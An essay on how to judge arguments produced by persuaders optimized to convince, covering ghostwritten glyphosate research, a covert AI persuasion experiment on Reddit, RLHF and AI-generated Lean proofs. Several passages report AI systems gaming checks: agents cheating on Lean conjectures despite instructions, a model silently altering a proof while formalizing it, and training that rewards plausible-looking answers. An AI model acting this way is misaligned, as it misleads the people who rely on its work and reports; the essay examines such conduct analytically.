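# Judging arguments made by people and AI systems optimized to persuade

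## What changes when an argument was made to persuade

Most arguments people meet come from someone who wants them accepted. Lawyers, lobbyists, advertisers and campaigners argue for a living, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, now argue on request. An optimized persuader is a person, organisation or AI system whose arguments have been selected, rewarded or trained to convince an audience. An argument's judge is the person or AI that must decide whether to accept it. A judge can consider an argument's merits (its premises, its steps and the sources it cites) and its origin (who or what produced it, with what aim, and how it was selected). Philosophers, courts and, more recently, AI researchers have disagreed about whether considering the merits is enough when an argument comes from an optimized persuader.

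In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weed killer Roundup. A pathologist and two toxicologists signed the review, which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017 a lawsuit brought to light internal emails from Monsanto, the company that developed the herbicide. In one of them an employee proposed to save money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way. Someone who had read the review in 2010 and found no fault with it would now have new evidence about who wrote it, even though the text was the same.

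The journal retracted the article in late 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Most of the concerns listed by its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, were that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors. That origin is disputed. Bayer, which has since bought Monsanto, says the acknowledgments made the company's part clear, and the medical college of the one surviving author found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. In 2026 sixty-six scientists (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues) demanded in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal reverse its decision. They argue that the retraction notice identifies no scientific flaw, that regulators with access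 to more data reached similar conclusions, and that people who distrust a paper should respond with a peer-reviewed rebuttal. Ten of the sixty-six disclose jobs, consulting, or legal and regulatory work connected with glyphosate interests. Readers must therefore decide whether to count the editorial's own origin against it when its argument is that a paper's origin should not matter.

Should the reader of 2010 believe the review less after 2017, and if so, by how much and for what reason?

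Some Reddit users faced the same question about arguments written by AI. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that shift their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. According to their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), these comments earned deltas at rates between 9% and 18%, depending on how the system wrote them, against 3% for human commenters. The margins deserve some caution because the researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, as those posts had since disappeared. The forum's moderators also object, in a notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that using several models for different jobs muddles the comparison. But The Decoder's *Researchers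 used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 137 deltas in all, and the people who gave them had weighed an argument and found it good before they learned that an AI had written it.

### The inquirer and the advocate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, uses a story about two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond, to explain what learning about an author's methods changes. Various unreliable signs hint at which box has the diamond. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a blank page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every true sign that points to B. An honest inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then writes an estimate at the bottom.

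The inquirer's page and the arguer's page may share many of their lines. But if the boxes had shown different signs, the inquirer would have written a different conclusion, while the arguer would have kept the same one and found other lines to support it. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence of which owner paid more, and it is evidence of where the diamond is only to the extent that owners with better boxes tend to bid higher. For the glyphosate review, the test is whether Monsanto's staff would have drafted a different conclusion if the studies had come out badly, which readers cannot learn from the review itself.

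### Three ways to optimize an argument

Persuaders can choose which facts to report, so the strength of a true report as evidence depends on how the speaker selected it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky's sequel to the story, uses a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both kinds equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%.

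The glyphosate review raises this worry too. According to *Retracted*, a report by ScienceAlert, the retraction notice criticizes the review for basing its assessment of cancer risk solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and leaving out long-term studies that others had already completed. Borgert and colleagues reply that those studies belonged to competitors, that Monsanto could not hand them over, and that the review disclosed the gap. If they are right, the studies were left out for a reason unrelated to their findings, and the omission is much less damaging.

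A persuader can also leave the facts alone and change the wording or framing, for example by telling the facts as a story or recasting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared such strategies in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a hundred-point scale before and after talking with a language model, which the researchers had randomly assigned one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique that campaigners developed for long personal conversations. One model averaged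 more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to supply facts and fewer than ten under the other instructions. On this evidence, the selection of facts deserves more suspicion than the rhetoric, at least when the persuader is a chatbot that can produce many facts at once.

The third method is to generate many whole arguments and keep the one that tests best. In Zurich, the system drafted sixteen replies to each post, a language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and the researchers posted the winner. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion, had the chatbot generate at least twelve candidates at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points with open-source models. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues had no detectable effect. The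 Zurich system trained on past winning comments also did worst of the three systems there. With the leading commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar.

Selecting among drafts can produce an argument optimized to persuade even when every author is honest. A campaign could commission essays from twenty sincere people, test them on sample audiences and publish the one that persuaded the most readers. Its author would have started from the evidence, as the inquirer does, but the audience would still be reading an optimized argument, and interviewing the author would not reveal this.

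### How training can reward seeming right

A language model can also become optimized to persuade without its developers intending it. Developers commonly finish a model's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then repeatedly adjust the language model to make it more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

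This loop measures approval rather than truth, and the two differ where raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. There, an answer that only looks right scores as well as one that is right, and training will favour it if it is easier to produce. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a small example, in which a reward model scored an agent that answered a person's question. When the correct answers were replaced with wrong ones, the reward model lowered its scores, but less for plausible answers than for incoherent ones. That is sensible grading, since a near miss deserves more than gibberish, and a single episode proves little. Still, scores like these encourage a model that does not know the answer to give a plausible one.

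Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor closely resembles an RLHF reward model, except that it predicts shifts in opinion instead of ratings. Developers train ordinary chatbots for approval, which may make them persuasive as a by-product.

### What a check consists of

A judge who wants to test an argument on its merits has to work through its steps to see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, look up its sources to see whether they support the claims it attributes to them, and search for what it leaves out.

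For the glyphosate review, an attentive reader could have done the first. The second was mostly impossible because the Monsanto studies were unpublished, and the third required knowing which studies other companies held. Looking up sources can also lead back to the persuader. Borgert and colleagues cite as confirmation a 2015 review by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who also co-wrote their editorial. The Monsanto email that mentions the 2000 paper proposes Greim as one of the scientists who might lend their names to the next one, though this does not show that he agreed to anything. But Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports a new inquiry into papers whose authors are mentioned in the Monsanto documents, and a conscientious reader would have to follow that too.

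Few readers have the time to check an argument thoroughly, and fewer have the knowledge. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, cite a Microsoft study of some 206,000 web pages, which found that visitors stayed no longer than 70 seconds on 80% of them. Wineburg, who studies how people judge what they read, told Education Week (2021) that readers who trust themselves to assess unfamiliar claims are fooling themselves unless they hold doctorates in half a dozen fields. Omissions are the hardest problem to spot, because nothing in the text points to them. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, found that people given only part of the relevant information assumed they had about as much as they needed and felt as competent to decide as anyone else. Which part they received strongly influenced what they decided.

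Intelligence and academic training do not make up for this. Wineburg and McGrew asked ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to assess articles on school bullying from two American bodies with similar names. One is the main association of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other is a splinter group of a few hundred that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants' conclusions about the splinter group's site were scored for quality from 0 to 2. The fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students thought the splinter group was more reliable. They and many of the historians had stayed on the page and read it, while one typical fact checker left after eight seconds to find out who ran it. The experiment shows that careful people can read a page and miss what its publisher is trying to do. It does not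 show that checking who published an article is the better way to find out whether its claims are true, because the scoring rewarded a correct description of the organisation.

Wineburg and McGrew mention earlier research in which mathematicians, by contrast, deliberately ignored a paper's author as a distraction. A proof, unlike a toxicology review, contains nearly everything a competent reader needs to test it.

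### A model of passing the check

Suppose a judge's check passes 60% of the arguments offered for true claims and 10% of those offered for false ones. These figures are invented, but it is realistic that some true claims get bad defences and some bad arguments pass. If the judge checks 1,000 arguments, half of them for true claims, then 300 arguments for true claims pass and 50 for false claims pass. Of the 350 that pass, about 86% support something true.

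The same result follows from odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate for true claims ÷ pass rate for false claims)

Here the ratio is 60 to 10, so passing the check multiplies a claim's odds by 6. A claim that started at 50% rises to about 86%, while one that started at 10% rises only to 40%. Failing the check multiplies the odds by 40/90, which lowers a 50% claim to about 31%.

How much a pass should count in a claim's favor depends only on the ratio of the pass rates for true and false claims. If a skilled persuader got 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones through, the factor would still be 6, and a judge would have no reason to trust a pass any less. A pass becomes weaker evidence if skill helps false claims proportionally more than true ones. Pass rates also depend on both the judge and the supply of arguments, so a judge who measured 60% and 10% on ordinary arguments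 has not measured the rates for arguments selected because they got past similar judges. An argument's origin might also affect the odds before the check, if claims that need paid defenders are true more or less often than others.

There are four main answers to what the judge should do. One is to check the argument and then ignore who made it, because a proper check already accounts for anything the source could reveal. Another is to treat the persuader's aim as evidence in its own right and discount even an argument that passes the check. A third, for judges who know they can't tell good arguments from bad in some field, is to refuse to be persuaded by any of them. The fourth, which courts and some AI researchers prefer, is to have persuaders argue against each other so that each exposes the other's faults.

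## The view that checking the argument is enough

Judging on the merits alone looks most reasonable when the judge can evaluate an argument as fully as an expert could. Yudkowsky made this case in 2007 in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Read the Sequences), using two examples. In the first, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. In the second, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics and explain it as well as they can. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument has several unsupported steps. Arthur gives David's claim a 90% chance of being true and Ernie's 10%.

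Barry and Charles then give Arthur full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, and he learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials. He still strongly favors David over Ernie, but now barely favors Barry over Charles. Once listeners have the whole argument, they have little left to learn from the speaker's authority, but if they know only the authority, they still want to hear the argument.

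Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and a sidewalk that is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because the night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler is then said to screen off the night.

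He draws the same kind of chain for arguments:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a judge who has the arguments in hand no longer needs the sign:

P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument)

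The same reasoning applies to distrust. If suspicion of Monsanto is only a guess about the quality of the glyphosate review, a reader who has established the review's quality can drop that suspicion.

### What the judge must be able to do

Yudkowsky sets demanding conditions for this. Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises", and he must look up the references. Ernie's credentials stop mattering only if Ernie has also given every step he took and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he listened to. People seldom write all of that down. If an expert left out some reasons, the expert's belief still provides information that the published argument lacks.

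Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can completely avoid relying on authority. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a weaker authority considered does not reveal what that person missed. Judging a single step of an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years to build. He would therefore believe a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more readily from E. T. Jaynes, who spent decades on the subject, than from himself. But he also holds that "algebra trumps authority", and cites a minor error he found in one of Jaynes's books.

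"Slightly" is plausible for algebra, where the counterevidence to a calculation is another calculation that anyone can do. But it understates the specialist's advantage in toxicology. A specialist would have been much more likely than an ordinary careful reader to know about the long-term studies missing from the glyphosate review.

### When the producer aims at belief

Yudkowsky's chain treats an argument's quality as something that the judge can see. What a judge actually sees is how good the argument looks, and an optimized persuader works on that directly. The diagram then needs a second arrow:

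truth → quality → how good the argument looks ← the persuader's aim

Yudkowsky's essay uses an example for another purpose that also illustrates the second arrow's effect. Someone rolls two dice. The first die gives no information about the second until the roller announces that they add up to seven, after which a six on the first means a one on the second. Truth and a persuader's aim are like the two dice, because either can make an argument look good. If a judge sees a convincing argument and then learns that its producer could have made it convincing whether or not its conclusion was true, the judge has less reason to think that truth is what made it convincing.

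Suppose ordinary authors have the pass rates from the earlier example, 60% for true claims and 10% for false ones, while optimized persuaders have pass rates of 90% and 45%. Each group supplies half the arguments and defends true claims half the time. If the judge does not know who wrote an argument, the average pass rates are 75% for true claims and 27.5% for false ones, so passing the check raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 73%. That probability rises to 86% if the judge then learns that an ordinary author wrote the argument, and falls to 67% if the author was an optimized persuader.

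A defender of the merits view can reasonably reply that this judge's check is poor. If persuaders could get only one false claim in a thousand past it, their success would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 900, and hardly anyone would need to ask who the persuaders were. The defender concludes that a persuader's aim matters only because the check lets false claims through, and that the remedy is a better check.

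### What a machine can check

Mathematics comes close to this ideal with proof assistants, which are programs that verify proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof as code. The program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, and an eloquent explanation has no effect on the outcome. Users can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add their own axioms, so a proper check must also rule out both.

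On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal AI system had shown that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the claim believed because, according to The Next Web, it was preparing to go public. OpenAI published a paper and a computer-checkable proof written in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says the Lean proof matters more, because anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

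Until recently, formalizing an argument took too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page paper. OpenAI reported doing it in 17 hours. The comparison overstates the saving because it sets human labor against clock time on systems that can run many agents at once, but even a much smaller saving would change which arguments are practical to formalize.

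People still have to do some of the checking. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists three tasks for outsiders: compile the code in a clean environment, audit the imports and axioms, and confirm that the formal theorem is the one in the official prize problem. By 20 September, its author had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had done them. Outsiders have good reason to do these checks. According to The Next Web, when DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 conjectures stated in Lean, 14% cheated after being told not to.

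A Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of it and asked for the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have believed a faulty proof.

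Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the paper and the Lean proof reach different bounds by different methods. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof, provided it states the theorem correctly. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately.

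Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it and isn't rewarded for staying close to the original argument, so it has an incentive to replace an argument that is wrong. They add that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in general, since resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That is a worst-case result, and a specialist can still compare one theorem with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

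A press release can depart further from the formal theorem than a paper. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists mathematically, and called this part of another of the prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a website of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the Lean code establishes only "weak existence", which the official text of the problem expressly excludes unless other properties come with it. The post is the work of one angry critic, who also calls the claims fraudulent, but whatever his tone, readers with the training can settle his main point by comparing the prize text with the formal statement.

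### One producer, two kinds of argument

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts therefore share a producer and its motives but differ in how readers can check them.

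One of the most striking manuscripts, at 199 pages, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. It claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can compare those nine lines with the claim and let the machine check the proof. Who wrote the 199 pages then makes almost no difference to whether the theorem is true. 72news.ru, *FT* (2026), reports that researchers have verified a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November. If the report is right, the theorem also has independent support, because it follows from the full hypothesis.

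The same release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new manuscripts from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after publication. A reader could correctly follow all 62 pages and still not know whether the conclusion holds.

Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. It withdrew the three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues call repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites the company's statement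 that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

By late November, mathematicians did not yet know whether most of the remaining proofs were correct. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects the majority to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries about the proofs that have not been verified in Lean, more than half of the total. A number theorist quoted by 72news.ru said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, had simplified his own work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and nobody had finished checking it.

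Selection matters for the unformalized proofs. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If, to use invented figures, the model solved 300 of them and wrote faulty proofs that passed screening for 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, or about one in five, would be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate the actual proportion. A theorem with a sound Lean proof and a faithful statement is correct regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve.

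### "A clever arguer said it"

The merits view is also supported by how easily suspicion of a source can be abused, since people can dismiss almost any unwelcome argument by saying that a clever arguer made it. Yudkowsky warns of this in Read the Sequences, in the same essay that shows how much the selection of evidence can matter. He writes that people who are annoyed by a contrary argument usually know the dispute already, including the best arguments on their own side. The opponent's argument therefore gives them no reason to imagine unseen facts in their favor, and they still have to deal with the facts it contains. A blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds is still evidence of a diamond when a paid arguer points it out.

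He himself limits the warning to people who are hearing about a question for the first time and from one side only. The harder cases are people who wrongly think they know a dispute, like the participants whom Gehlbach and colleagues gave only part of the relevant information. Someone's annoyance at an argument is therefore poor evidence that they know the other side's case.

The warning is a stronger objection to dismissing an argument than to discounting it. In the invented example above, an argument from an optimized persuader that passes the check still doubles the odds of its claim. To ignore it completely, a judge would have to believe that the persuader gets false claims past the check as often as true ones. A judge should also apply the same discount to sources they like. The Monsanto emails came out through a lawsuit, in which the lawyers on both sides were paid to persuade. A reader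 can reasonably give the emails weight because Monsanto's employees wrote them before the case began, but should remember that lawyers had reasons for choosing which ones to publicize.

In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and that "open" on the website listing the problems meant only that its owner knew of no solution. A proof assistant would not have caught the mistake, since the proofs could all have been valid even though they weren't new. When OpenAI later announced a solution to another Erdős problem, eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* sensibly treated the earlier episode as a reason for closer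 scrutiny. It was right to doubt OpenAI's publicity, but someone who had decided in 2025 to ignore its mathematics altogether would have wrongly rejected the zeta theorem.

Where an argument comes from also influences whether anyone checks it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. With 722 manuscripts and few qualified readers, mathematicians have to choose which to open before they know anything about their merits, and the sender's name is one of the few pieces of information they have.

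## The view that the persuader's aim is evidence

A mathematician may use the sender's name to decide which manuscripts to check. A stronger view is that the persuader's aim should still count as evidence after the check, even when the judge has found nothing wrong. Yudkowsky's coin example is the clearest case for this view, because the speaker makes only true statements and a listener who checked each one would find no errors.

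### One report under four rules

The coin favors either heads or tails by two to one, and the listener hears that the fourth, sixth and ninth of ten flips came up heads. The earlier example compared a speaker who chose those flips in advance with one who reports every head. Yudkowsky writes in Read the Sequences that the probability that the coin favors heads "could be almost anything", and two more rules for choosing which flips to report help show the range.

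| Speaker's rule | Odds that the coin favors heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 to 1 | 8/9, or 89% |
| Report three heads picked at random, if there are at least three | 1.42 to 1 | 59% |
| Report the first three heads | 1 to 8 | 1/9, or 11% |
| Report every head | 1 to 16 | 1/17, or 6% |

A speaker who picks three heads at random can do so whenever the ten flips include at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70.1% of the time with a tails-biased one, so being able to name three heads is hardly evidence of a heads bias. A speaker who names the first three heads also reveals that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails, and those six tails outweigh the three heads.

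Yudkowsky compares this with a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find $100,000, and the host then opens another door onto an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether switching to the remaining door helps depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

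This is consistent with Yudkowsky's other claim, that a full argument screens off its author. A listener who saw all ten flips would count three heads and seven tails, arrive at 6%, and not need the speaker's rule. The rule matters only as evidence about the seven flips the listener did not see. So the two views differ mainly over how often a judge has seen everything relevant to a question, which is rare outside mathematics.

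### What a skeptical listener can infer from silence

Speakers seldom state their rule, but in separate 1981 papers the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a listener can sometimes deduce it from the speaker's interests.

Suppose the speaker wants the listener to believe that the coin favors heads, has seen all ten flips, and can prove the result of any flip but cannot lie. The listener assumes that every flip the speaker leaves out was tails. If the speaker saw five heads but reports only three, the listener concludes that there were only three, so the speaker would do better to report all five. Every such speaker has the same reason to report every head, so the listener's assumption is correct, and a report of three heads means a 6% probability that the coin favors heads.

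In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, if the seller of the best product proves its quality, buyers lower their estimate of all the sellers who stay silent. That gives the second-best seller a reason to prove quality too, then the third-best, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by it. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who displays a chart on which one model has a lower total lifetime cost. A buyer who follows the theory will ask what other charts the salesman could have shown, and take their absence as bad news.

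*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on health care, education, finance and other markets, and reports that unraveling often fails to happen. If unraveling generally happened, a persuader's selection of facts would do little harm.

One reason is that the listener may not know what the speaker knows. Suppose the speaker had an even chance of seeing each flip. An unmentioned flip may now be a tail or one that the speaker missed. The chance that a flip goes unmentioned is 2/3 with a heads-biased coin and 5/6 with a tails-biased one, so each silence multiplies the odds that the coin is heads-biased by 0.8, rather than by 0.5 as before. Three reported heads and seven silences then give odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that sellers of poor goods can exploit this by staying silent, because buyers can't tell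 them from sellers who don't know the quality of what they have. Borgert and colleagues likewise gave an innocent reason for the gap in the glyphosate review, which was that Monsanto could not hand over its competitors' studies.

Speaking must also be easy and inexpensive. Sellers often pay a fee for certification, as Dranove and Jin note, and a seller of decent but unremarkable goods may decide the certificate isn't worth the fee. Writers face length limits. A speaker with room for only three facts follows something like the second rule in the table, so the listener can no longer treat the other seven flips as tails.

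It also has to be clear what would count as good news. In *Strategic Information Disclosure*, Hotz and Xiao (2006) analyze products with several attributes and buyers who value those attributes differently. They show that for some mixes of buyers, a firm may not disclose quality even when disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad. A buyer who took silence as an admission of low quality would then be wrong about the good products.

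Finally, listeners have to be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. On average, they predicted the receivers' behavior accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Many receivers were too trusting about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback, which most readers of persuasive writing don't get. Readers of the glyphosate review, for example, waited seventeen years to learn about the emails.

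### The best of ten arguments

A persuader can also discard whole arguments, and readers can't count these the way they can count unmentioned flips. The invented judge from earlier passes 60% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. A persuader who knows this judge well enough to tell which arguments would pass can draft ten independent ones for a claim and present the one most likely to pass.

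A false claim now fails only if all ten drafts would have failed. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so false claims pass 65% of the time. True claims fail only about once in 10,000 times. Passing the check therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.5 instead of 6, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 61% instead of 86%. This happens even though the judge still reads one argument, as carefully as before, and makes no new kind of mistake.

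If q is the pass rate for false claims and n is the number of independent attempts, then

pass rate for false claims after selection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When n times q is far below one, this is close to n × q. With ten or more attempts, true claims nearly always pass, so a pass multiplies the odds by roughly 1/(n × q). The exact factors, for a judge who passes 60% of single arguments for true claims, are these:

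| False claims that pass on one attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 60 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 100 | 10 |

With the strictest check in the table, a claim that started at 50% rises to 99.8% when its argument passes. Learning that the persuader chose the best of ten drafts lowers that to 99.0%, which would change few decisions. With the loosest check and a hundred drafts, passing is no evidence for the claim. An argument's origin therefore matters a great deal unless the pass rate for false claims times the number of attempts is far below one. Even then, it matters for claims that start out very improbable. A claim that started at one in a thousand would rise to 38% after passing the strictest check on a single attempt, but only to 9% if the argument was the best of ten.

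This explains the difference between Lean proofs and essays. An AI system that revises its code until Lean accepts it may make thousands of attempts, but the chance that Lean will accept any one proof of a false theorem is so close to zero that the overall chance stays tiny. The same system is much more likely to get a misleading description of the theorem past a tired reader, so the number of attempts matters more there.

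The table also shows that making ten times as many attempts cancels out a check that is ten times stricter. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, a 2024 paper on computational complexity, treats the computing a brain or machine must do to produce a persuasive message as a key driver of the resources persuasion takes. If language models make each attempt easier, persuaders can make more of them, and a pass will mean less unless judges change how they check.

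However, the figure of 1.5 is close to a worst case. It applies only if the drafts are independent, and ten drafts with the same hidden flaw amount to one attempt. That may be why selection added so little with the leading commercial models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The figure also depends on the persuader predicting the judge's reactions. Test audiences and prediction programs are imperfect substitutes for the judge, and the less they resemble the judge, the closer the factor stays to 6.

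Twenty essays by twenty sincere authors are closer to independent. If a campaign knew which one the judge would pass and published it, a pass would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.14, raising its probability from 50% to 53%. The author's honesty would not raise these figures. Readers also rarely know how many drafts there were. A judge who thinks one draft and ten drafts are equally likely should multiply the odds by about 2.1, so a persuader who wrote only one gets less credit than if the judge knew that.

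### Choosing how to read the facts

Persuaders can also lay out every fact and choose only the interpretation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor estimating the chance that the sixth will succeed starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the same success rate applied to all five startups, the right estimate is 57%. But someone who wants the investor's money proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. On that view, the estimate rises to 80%.

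The persuader's account, that the success rate changed after the second startup, also fits the record better. The chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1 in 12 under that account and 1 in 60 if the rate stayed the same. An investor who prefers the account that makes the record more probable will therefore favor the persuader's by a factor of five, even if the rate never changed. Looking for omissions does not help, since the investor has the complete record.

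The investor should take into account that the persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results. The change could have come after the first, second, third or fourth startup, and the persuader picked the one that fits best, as with the best of ten drafts. If the investor had no reason beforehand to expect one turning point over another, the fair comparison uses the average fit of all four, and the factor falls from 5 to about 2.3. An investor who initially thought a constant rate and a changing rate equally likely would then put the sixth startup's chances at 70%.

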